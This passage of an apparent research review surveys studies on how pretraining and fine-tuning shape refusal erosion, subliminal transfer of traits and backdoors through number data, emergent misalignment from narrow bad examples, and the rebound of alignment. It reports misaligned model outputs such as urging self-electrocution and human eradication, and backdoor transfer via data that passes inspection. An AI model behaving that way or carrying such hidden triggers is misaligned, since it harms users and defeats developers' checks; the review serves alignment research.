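The effect occurs with reinforcement learning as well as DPO. Lu and colleagues took the web-text and safety-text branches after SFT and trained them with reinforcement learning to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The branches learned about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and 6.1 in the safety-text branch. On a second arithmetic task, both reached about 40% accuracy, and refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. The arithmetic reward did not encourage either branch to stop refusing, so the lost refusals were a side effect.

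They also repeated the DPO comparison on Pythia-1B, an open model from a different family, at about 50 billion tokens. Refusal fell 25.3 points in the web-text branch and 10.5 points in the safety-text branch. The two branches were less well matched in this comparison. The safety-text branch started lower, at 79.6% against 84.3%, but still finished ten points higher.

### Weaker effects later in pretraining, and refusals nobody wanted

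The protection shrinks when the same 500 million tokens come later in pretraining. On the full lists of requests, including those that overlapped with the safety text, the protection was 9.1 points for branches that split off at 49 billion tokens. It fell to 3.0 at 504 billion, with large differences between runs, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion. Finished models have usually been pretrained on trillions of tokens, so a final window of this size would probably do little to protect them.

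Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the relative dose, meaning the size of the window as a share of earlier training. This share fell from about 1% to 0.1% and then to about 0.01%. They support this with tests of smaller windows at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, where 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. If they are right, a model with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to get the effect seen at that checkpoint, far more than the 219 million unique tokens in their collection.

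At 4 trillion tokens, there was also less room to protect refusals. The web-text branch still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it can have lost at most about 15 percentage points. A more mature model may keep refusing more reliably, whatever text comes last.

Where the protection appeared, it also preserved refusals of harmless or borderline requests that resemble harmful ones. On a list of such requests, the safety-text branch kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web-text branch, an advantage as large as on any of the harmful lists in the same comparison. In Pythia, however, both branches refused about 38% of these requests, so the side effect may not be inevitable. The safety-text OLMo branch also scored 0.9 points lower on tests of general ability.

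The extra refusals also did not clearly make the model's output safer. When a classifier rated how harmful the answers were, the ratings differed at most weakly between the branches. One possible reason is that a model this small often gives a useless answer when it doesn't refuse. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a change in how easily refusal erodes. They also tested sycophancy and other values and found no stable effect.

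### A basin boundary or a difference in susceptibility

A basin boundary would produce a jump, with checkpoints on one side keeping their refusals, those on the other losing them, and little in between. Lu and colleagues' results look more gradual. Every branch lost refusal under DPO, with average losses of 24, 32 and 38 points, and smaller windows of safety text gave less protection. Averages over many requests can hide jumps on individual requests, but these averages show no sign of two separate outcomes.

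The gap also seems to grow in proportion to the total loss. When Lu and colleagues ran DPO from the same SFT checkpoints on a smaller set of human preferences, the web-text branch lost 9.1 points of refusal and the safety-text branch lost 6.8, about a quarter less, as with the main data.

Suppose DPO removes a fixed fraction of the remaining refusals at each step. The main results then imply that the web-text branch loses refusal about 1.4 times as fast as the safety-text branch, and the smaller data set gives a ratio of about 1.3. If DPO continued at the rates in the main experiment, the gap would peak at about 11 points after 2.8 times as much training and be below 3 points after ten times as much, because both branches would have few refusals left. Two branches in different basins would stay apart permanently, so a much longer DPO run could show whether the branches are in different basins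 or only lose refusal at different rates.

During DPO, the safety-text branch overtook the web-text branch, just as the model trained on negative documents overtook its baseline in *Alignment Pretraining*. The refusal rate after SFT therefore can't be the only thing that matters about a checkpoint. How firmly each branch refuses may also matter. Lu and colleagues had the models write the most probable token at every step, so a refusal that was barely more probable than compliance counted the same as a near-certain one.

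For example, suppose the log-odds of refusal are 2 in one model and 4 in the other, and DPO lowers both by 3. Both models refuse before DPO, but only the second refuses after it. Their refusal rates diverge even though their log-odds stay 2 apart. In this case, a test that recorded probabilities would have revealed the difference before DPO began.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares sets of add-on weights that had learned to solve reasoning problems through different training, then lost different amounts of that skill in the same later training. Models whose token probabilities had moved further from the original model's before the later training generally lost more skill, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten models. Models that had practised on repeated solutions had moved further and lost more.

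Lu and colleagues did not find where the difference between their branches lies. In the one run they checked, DPO changed the weights of both branches by the same amount, about 0.17% of their length, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety-text branch kept its refusals. A known direction in the model's internal state associated with refusal did not clearly separate the branches either.

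### Identical outputs and rounding errors

Two checkpoints can give identical output probabilities and still respond differently to the same training. In a transformer's attention layers, a developer can double one set of weights and halve another without changing the model's outputs. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) reports that two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in this way made different predictions after 200 identical fine-tuning updates. When both copies were converted to a standard form before training, they followed the same path. The explanation is the same as for the models (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), which have the same product but learn at different speeds. Pretraining can create imbalances between these sets of weights by itself. They grew large in some layers of Pythia-410M but stayed near zero in Pythia-1B.

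The checkpoint with the best test score can also be the worse starting point for further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) trained versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct on different mathematics data during SFT, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to each. The versions trained on varied examples scored about 5% lower after SFT than those trained on repeated examples, but about 6% higher after reinforcement learning.

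*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports the most extreme sensitivity. Every run used the same starting checkpoint and seed, and the runs differed only in how the hardware divided each batch into smaller pieces, which slightly alters the rounding of numbers. Across six such divisions, reinforcement learning produced models that disclosed their failures from 19% to 85% of the time, while the share of problems they solved varied only from 33% to 46%. Repeating a run with the same division gave exactly the same result all five times, so rounding was the only source of the difference.

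This is better evidence of final-state sensitivity than Lu and colleagues' experiment because the initial difference is much smaller, but it doesn't establish that there are two basins. Training rewarded correct solutions, which may leave a model free to report its failures in many ways, and six runs are too few to show whether the results cluster. Researchers who compare two checkpoints with one reinforcement learning run each could also mistake the effect of rounding errors for an effect of the checkpoint.

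### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Lu and colleagues' branches differ in how much of a behaviour they lose. The starting model can also affect which new behaviour it picks up from the same data, as in subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the basic experiment:

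1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of apparently random numbers.
3. The experimenters discard any answer that contains something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same base model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers.

The student often comes to name the owl as its favourite animal, even though its training data never mention animals. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model chose the cat 3.1% of the time, and the student 91.1%. A control student, whose teacher had no such instruction, chose it 2.9% of the time.

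Transfer is usually strong only when the teacher and student start from the same model. So if two students start with an equally weak preference for owls, training both on the same numbers may make only one of them prefer owls.

A simpler version of the experiment uses small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student trains only on images of random noise, learning to copy the teacher's extra outputs. In Li and colleagues' test, a student that started from the same random weights as the teacher then recognised 75.2% of digits, while one that started from different weights recognised 9.5%, about what guessing would give.

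### The one-step gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues explained the role of the shared start with an argument about a single training step. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models, and let L be the loss that measures the trait, such as errors in recognising digits. The teacher takes one small step,

Δ = −η∇L(θ₀).

Now take any one output h that the student will copy, and let g be its gradient, the direction in weight space that raises h fastest. The teacher's step changes h by about g·Δ. The student starts at θ₀ and takes a step to reduce ½(h − h_T)², where h_T is the teacher's output. With a step size of ε, the student's step is

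s = ε(g·Δ)g.

Its component in the teacher's direction has the same sign as

s·Δ = ε(g·Δ)²,

which is a square and so can't be negative. The student's loss on the trait changes by about ∇L·s = −(ε/η)(g·Δ)², so it falls or stays the same. The output h need not have anything to do with the trait. It only has to depend on some of the weights that the teacher changed.

If the student starts from a different checkpoint, the gradient of h differs, and the student's step may point towards the teacher's or away from it. Suppose one weight, w₁, sets a model's preference for owls, and its number output is w₁ + w₂. Both weights start at zero. A teacher that raises w₁ to 0.1 also raises its number output to 0.1. A student whose output is also w₁ + w₂ matches the teacher's by raising both weights to 0.05, which gives it half the teacher's preference for owls. But if another model's number output is w₂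 − w₁, the same training moves its weights to w₁ = −0.05 and w₂ = 0.05, which lowers its preference for owls.

The argument covers one small step, but real students take thousands and move away from the shared start. Li and colleagues extend it to many steps. One term in their result can't be negative, but other terms, which they treat as noise that averages out, can outweigh it on any single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) used 100 runs of the digit experiment to test whether the alignment lasts. To a first approximation, the copying step also reduced the digit loss on 78% of steps. The alignment was very weak, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but its effect accumulated, and students reached an average accuracy of 55%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits,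 accuracy fell to 10%, though the students copied the extra outputs just as well.

### When the trait doesn't transfer

In language models, transfer depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning and was weak when LoRA's small added matrices had a very low or very high rank. The rank limits how many independent directions of change each matrix allows. Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 examples, a student with rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

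Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once Feng and colleagues used 500,000 different examples, so the transfer doesn't require LoRA. Repeating a small data set many times did not have the same effect. They argue that restricting the student, or giving it more examples to fit, favours simple changes, such as a liking for cats, over memorising individual lists.

The trait may also appear only when the system prompt matches the one used in training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. One student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. A developer who tests the model with a different prompt could easily miss such a trait.

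Some traits don't transfer even under good conditions. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns a similar vector. They added such vectors directly for 16 animals. For four of the animals, this had no effect on the model's preferences, and students also failed to learn those four from numbers. Because models represent concepts differently, a vector that explains one model's numbers explains another's less well. Feng and colleagues later obtained transfer with plain SGD and enough data, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that it requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

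In language models, a shared starting point greatly helps a student pick up its teacher's preferences, but it isn't strictly required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models and varied what the teacher and student had in common. They counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and measured how much those students had gained over their own controls.

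| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

In Pythia, the initial random weights still matter after a whole pretraining run, but sharing them is much less effective than sharing the finished checkpoint. In a set of OLMo models, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing. Students identical to the teacher also had no consistent advantage when they learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token instead of from the numbers it generated. Those probabilities carry more direct information about the trait, including how likely the teacher is to write the animal's name.

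Tang and colleagues also trained students from different checkpoints of the same pretraining run. Students from early checkpoints acquired little from the teachers' numbers, and later ones generally acquired more, with a sharp rise at a point that varied between models. A checkpoint could pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly. In Pythia, the product of a score for the teacher's checkpoint and a score for the student's, corrected for how close the two were in training, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Like Lu and colleagues' branches, these checkpoints differ in how strongly the same data affect them, and the results can be explained without a boundary between basins.

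Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) demonstrates that the same process can also transfer a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and a tendency to hack in a task where the model acts as an agent. The transfer was sensitive to the details of the set-up. A data set that passes every inspection for harmful content could therefore be safe for one checkpoint but not for another, particularly if the second checkpoint generated the data.

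## Do models from different starts converge, or return to where they began?

If training has attractors, models that start out different should become more alike, and a model pushed away from an attractor should return to it. Researchers have reported results like both of these. Many sets of narrowly bad examples seem to lead models to the same broad misalignment, and models that have learned to refuse harmful requests seem to slip back easily towards their earlier behaviour.

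### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for humans to be eradicated. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

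Even then, the model usually behaved well, though it misbehaved more often than before fine-tuning. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers to eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions because they produced interesting answers. Their own insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

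Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and by rewarding them for exploiting flaws in a task. The main reason to suspect an attractor is that such different kinds of training lead to similar misbehaviour.

### Why training might favour the broad solution

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model trained on insecure code usually learns more than just to write insecure code. They could train a narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only on the topic of its training data, by penalising changes to its answers on other topics. They compared this with the general solution, in which the model misbehaves on other topics too, for efficiency (how low a loss a change of a given size achieves) and stability (how little the loss rises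 when someone disturbs the solution). The general solution did better on both. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues also found that different misaligned fine-tunes converge towards a shared direction in the model's internal state, and that this direction has more influence on pretraining text than the narrow one.

Efficiency explains where training goes from the usual start, but it doesn't by itself make other starts lead to the same place. Suppose a model has one weight, g, that makes its advice worse on every topic, and another, n, that affects only medical advice. Pretraining has already built the mechanisms g uses, so g has three times the effect of n, and the loss on examples of bad medical advice is ½(1 − 3g − n)². From g = n = 0, training raises g three times as fast as n and ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1, where g accounts for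 90% of the bad medical advice. But a model that starts at g = 0 and n = 1 already has zero loss, so training doesn't move it. Other starts would lead to the same place only if something else, such as weight decay, moved the model along the line of zero-loss solutions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence that misaligned models compute their answers in the same way. Removing a small set of directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the chosen directions to the original model produced broad misalignment without any fine-tuning. The paper notes that a general lift in alignment could also explain the drop to zero. Blocking the same directions in the weight updates had no effect, so fine-tuned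 models may compute their answers in the same way without ending up in the same region of weight space.

Most of this evidence comes from giving one model different data. A basin of attraction concerns what happens when different starting models receive the same data, and those models can differ a good deal. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers that misaligned models gave to other questions. A randomly chosen insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one 87% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60% of the time in a Qwen model (chance is 50%). They measured this in models that were already misaligned, so the similarity could partly be a result of the misalignment.

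### Different routes from the same model

The same bad examples might produce a better-behaved model if training took another route. To look for such a model, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules. Some schedules raised the rate again several times, which can move a model from one loss valley to another. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one model had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

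The largest such gap shrank with more test questions. On a 100-point scale of harmlessness, it was 15.7 points with 24 questions about harmful topics, 9.6 with 50, 4.9 with 100 and 2.1 with 320. If the two solutions really differed, the gap would have levelled off, so most of it was probably noise. Training loss predicted the scores fairly well. With all 320 questions, its correlations with the two measures of alignment had magnitudes of 0.75 and 0.84, and runs that fitted the bad advice better were less aligned.

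Zhang and colleagues warn in their talk slides that they may not have found meaningfully different minima. If all the runs stayed in one basin, their agreement is little evidence about whether other basins exist. The runs also began from the same model and trained only LoRA's small added matrices, so they don't test where a different checkpoint would have led.

The misaligned models had not simply gone back to behaving like the pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness of the misaligned and pretrained models' answers to each test question. The correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's score on a question accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned model's score. On the 320 questions about harmful topics, typical scores also differed significantly in all seven comparisons.

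Even the weak correlation may not come from pretraining, because some questions probably elicit harmful answers from any model. As a control, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing each misaligned model with a pretrained model from another family. If the correlation were just as high across families, it would come from the questions.

### Different models on the same data

Schreiber and Goldstein came closer to testing for attraction. They gave 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, the same training on insecure code. Each model then completed each of 240 neutral half-sentences three times. One was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Any fine-tuning can lower such scores, so they trained a second copy of each model on secure code and measured how much lower the insecure copy scored.

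In their full table of results, two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, three with one seed and six with neither. The twelfth model had a result for only one seed, which was not significant. The table below gives the difference in score for seven of the models. An asterisk means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
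|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat version) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The count of two in 12 depends heavily on the cut-off. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed it on the first seed, with a probability of 5.1%. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base missed it even though its difference was larger than the one that counted as significant for Qwen3-235B. Averaged over both seeds, the differences for the five affected models are about 3.7, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7, with no clear gap between models that became misaligned and models that didn't. This looks more like varying susceptibility than a boundary between basins.

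The base and chat versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 share their pretraining, but the average effect is twice as large in the chat version. Pretraining alone can't explain that gap, although the base version's results are imprecise. Post-training may have given the chat version more alignment to lose. In Qwen3-30B, however, the base version showed the effect on one seed and the chat version on neither, so post-training doesn't always make a model more susceptible.

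Larger models were affected more, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect across 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects could be driving this correlation. Only models with more than 200 billion weights showed the effect on both seeds.

Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. But initial alignment did not predict how much worse the copy trained on insecure code was than the copy trained on secure code (−0.15). Well-aligned models may therefore lose more alignment in any fine-tuning, whether or not the code is secure.

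### Late misalignment and early stopping

The affected models usually became misaligned after they had learned most of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the insecure copy was not significantly less aligned than the secure one. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, these checkpoints had on average 93% of the final skill at writing insecure code, and five of the seven had at least 90%. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, alignment held until step 8 of 40, when the model had 93% of the final skill, and then fell sharply.

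This fits the idea that a model finds a narrow solution first and then drifts to the general one. It also fits a simpler account based on Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment usually grows with the logarithm of the fall in loss. In that case, halving a small loss adds as much misalignment as halving a large one, so much of the misalignment can appear after the model has nearly mastered the task. A checkpoint that passes a significance test may also already be slightly misaligned.

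Models agree more when the training data are closer to the behaviour being tested. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. The misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through training on average, and stopping early never avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. Their test includes questions about human safety, so some of the misalignment is behaviour the models were directly trained on. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful on a separate test. Tice and colleagues' four models, which were pretrained on different text about AI, all became misaligned after training on each narrow data set.

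### Similar rates, different behaviour

Even where two models reach the same misalignment rate, they may misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the topic of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after, they defined the shift as

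(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5.

The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and showed no clear relationship with model size. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's result for models above 200 billion weights, because the largest model here had 70 billion. Qwen's near-zero shift may reflect the training method. Only 16 of its 64 layers have ordinary attention, so LoRA left many of the weights that mix information between tokens unchanged. Ministral's general ability fell by almost seven percentage points, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

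Domingues and colleagues then compared the 104 fine-tuned models with one another. In 1,317 pairs, both models had exactly the same misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. The two models in a typical one of these pairs still differed by 0.28 on at least one of the eight behaviours, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. The largest difference was most often in deception. The eight questions also did not detect a change in behaviour after training on insecure code. Averaged over the eight models, the misalignment rate after this training was 0.00, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

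The profiles looked more alike at the highest rates, where five models with rates between 45% and 48% had largely overlapping profiles. We would expect this if strongly misaligned models converge, but models that misbehave on nearly everything also have less room to differ. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so chance in training could account for some of the differences.

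### Why pretraining might pull a model back

The second kind of attraction would be towards pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, and argue for it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/8 needs three. The training loss therefore also measures the size of the compressed data.

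Ji and colleagues treat the finished model as a limited-capacity compressor of three pooled data sets: a large one from pretraining, a small one from alignment and an even smaller one from later fine-tuning. Each data set counts in proportion to its size. Under an assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts, they prove that adding fine-tuning data worsens compression of the other two data sets by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining data are a thousand times as large as the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

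Simple counting gives much the same result. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a request from 1,000 alignment examples, and then sees 100 examples of complying. If its predictions match the proportions across all 1,100 examples, the probability of refusal falls from 100% to 91%. If it had instead learned a habit from a million pretraining examples, 100 contrary examples would lower the probability of that habit only to 99.99%.

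The argument from the counting example also has two limits. First, the order of the examples doesn't affect a pooled count, but it does affect real training, as Lu and colleagues found with safety text and web text. Second, the argument explains why a habit with little data behind it is fragile, but it doesn't show that anything pulls the model back to its pretrained habits. The 100 new examples lower the refusal rate because they show compliance, and 100 more refusals would have kept it at 100%.

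### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of a more deeply aligned model to revert faster. Bach and colleagues describe rebound as the effect of a restoring force that grows as alignment moves the model further from its pretrained state.

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the answers of later ones, and later copies to imitate the answers of earlier ones. The second direction gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

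The two directions use different answers as training data, so a lower loss going back doesn't necessarily mean that going back is easier. Suppose one model says yes half the time and another says yes 90% of the time. A model that imitated each one perfectly would still have an average loss of 0.69 on the first model's answers and 0.33 on the second's, because the second model is more predictable. The earlier copies' answers might likewise have been easier to predict. The backward runs also went back only to earlier stages of fine-tuning, not to the pretrained model.

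To test rebound, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The positive examples were favourable film reviews in one task and safe answers in the other. Models with more positive training started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off, and ended up lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion weights) and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining (up to 3 trillion tokens).

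We would expect any model to fall fast and then slow down if it moves towards its new training data at a speed proportional to the distance left. A model that starts higher has further to go, so it falls faster. This can't explain why models with more positive training ended up lower, because a model that starts higher would not drop below one that starts lower. The compression argument doesn't readily explain it either, since it implies that a larger alignment data set should be harder to disturb, just as 10,000 refusals outweigh 100 contrary examples more easily than 1,000 refusals do.

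Greater sensitivity might be part of the explanation. In the overtraining experiments, longer pretraining made small models more vulnerable even to random noise, which doesn't push a model towards its pretraining. Ji and colleagues say they couldn't test elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

### Does reversal need new data?

A model's weights do not move back by themselves when training stops, as a stretched spring does when released. Any reversal requires further training, and the data used for that training may be what causes the reversal. Ji and colleagues call a model elastic if a simple procedure, using a new data set much smaller than the alignment data, returns it close to its earlier behaviour. Elasticity in this sense describes how easily someone can undo alignment. In the rebound experiments, the new data also taught the opposite of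 what the model had learned.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound force from the equations of supervised fine-tuning. They split the effect of a training step on the probability of a safe answer, s, into two parts. The driving force comes from the training data, and the rebound force from the model's own current answers. In the simplest version of the equations, where safe and unsafe answers share no words, the rebound force is

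−s·c₊ + (1 − s)·c₋,

where c₊ and c₋ measure how narrow the model's safe and unsafe answers are. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten.

The rebound force is zero at a resting point, s = c₋/(c₊ + c₋). If c₋ is 0.1 and the model always refuses in the same words, the resting point is about 9%. If its refusals are as varied as its unsafe answers, the resting point is 50%. A model with narrow refusals should therefore lose them more easily. The formula has no term for the pretrained model, so the force doesn't pull the model back toward it.

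The rebound force also can't act without training data. Suppose there is only one safe answer and one unsafe answer, a share p of the training examples are safe, and the model gives the safe answer with probability s. The rebound force is then 1 − 2s and the driving force is 2p − 1, which add up to 2(p − s). The model therefore moves towards the share of safe answers in the data and stops when it matches that share. In the full equations, the two forces also cancel whenever the model already predicts the training data correctly, so the rebound force is one of the two terms in the ordinary error signal.

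### Reversal in both directions

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, after brief training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. When they trained the models on safe answers and then on unsafe ones, safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the training on safe answers had lasted. In the opposite experiment, they made models broadly misaligned, then removed most of the misalignment with a few steps of training on harmless answers.

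Quick reversal in both directions counts against broad misalignment as a strong attractor. If models from many starting points ended up broadly misaligned and tended to stay that way, a few harmless examples should not have been enough to reverse it. The misaligned models' move towards safety is also hard to reconcile with a pull towards unsafe pretrained behaviour. Both experiments would fit a return to intermediate behaviour, but they would also fit models adopting the behaviour in their latest training data.

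Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two forces by replacing the unsafe answers in the second stage with Alpaca, which doesn't target safety. Refusals still eroded, and did so faster in models whose safety data had used a fixed template than in models with varied safety data, even at the same safety level. This supports their prediction about narrowness. It is less clear whether the result isolates the rebound force, because Alpaca teaches a model to comply with requests and the models had already trained on it before the first stage. The second stage therefore partly repeated the training that had produced their starting behaviour.

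If there is a restoring force, training an aligned model and a misaligned model on the same neutral data should make the first less aligned and the second more aligned until they reach the same level. Tice and colleagues' models stayed close to their separate levels after further training on unrelated data. If pretraining exerts a general pull, it was too weak to show up in that experiment.

### Faster learning the second time

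A model can retain effects of earlier training even after its behaviour has returned to its starting level. Huang and colleagues trained models in a third stage on the same data as the first. They started this stage from checkpoints where the effects of earlier training had apparently worn off, choosing those with scores as close as possible to the starting level. The longer a model had spent in the first stage, the faster it learned in the third. They call this the rehearsal priming effect. It appeared in averages over three seeds for safe answers, broad misalignment, and both favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

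A small example shows how this can happen. Let a model's tendency to refuse be uv − c, where the first stage trains u and v and the second trains c. The model starts with u = v = 0.5 and c = 0, which gives a tendency of 0.25. The first stage raises u and v to 1, which raises the tendency to 1. The second stage raises c to 0.75, which returns the tendency to 0.25 but leaves u and v at 1. When training on u and v resumes, the same error changes the tendency four times as fast as it did at the start, because the speed is proportional to u² + v², which has risen from 0.5 to 2.

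Huang and colleagues point out that elasticity doesn't explain this lasting trace. The trace is also evidence against the idea that reversal returns a model to its old place in weight space, since the model would then have relearned only as fast as it first learned. The practical danger for developers is that a misaligned model may pass every behavioural test after further training, yet need only a few bad examples to become broadly misaligned again.

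Small features of the data, such as answer length, can make a model appear to return to a stable aligned state. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, about 40 safe examples realigned it, and a second round of risky advice then had little effect. In these data, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

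They also looked for a sudden turn in the path of the weights. Earlier work had linked such a turn to the onset of misalignment, and it might have marked the crossing of a boundary. With a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the path turned sharply at about step 200 of the first stage. It didn't turn in the later stages, even though the model's behaviour also changed during them.

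## Telling the effect of the checkpoint from chance

Three of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other, so a single run of any of them could have shown significant misalignment or not. Comparisons between checkpoints carry the same risk, and the pretraining seed adds another source of chance.

### What adds up to a difference

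Suppose a researcher pretrains one model on web text and another on web text plus stories about well-behaved AI systems. After identical post-training, the second model refuses more harmful requests. The stories may be the reason, but the difference may also be due to chance. Repeating the pretraining on the same text would have produced a different checkpoint, repeating the post-training a different finished model, and repeating the tests a different score.

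If these contributions are independent, the variance of the scores is their sum:

V = C + R + P + M.

C is the variance due to the pretraining condition, such as the choice of text. R comes from chance in the pretraining run, P from chance in post-training, and M from noise in the test.

The effect of the checkpoint is C and R together. A developer choosing between two saved checkpoints only needs to know that the gap between them is too large for P and M to explain, whether it comes from the pretraining text or from chance. A researcher who wants to know whether the stories make models safer also has to rule out R, which requires more than one pretraining run for each kind of text.

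P and M alone can be large. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small chat models on general instructions with five seeds and gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores, because its output was partly random.

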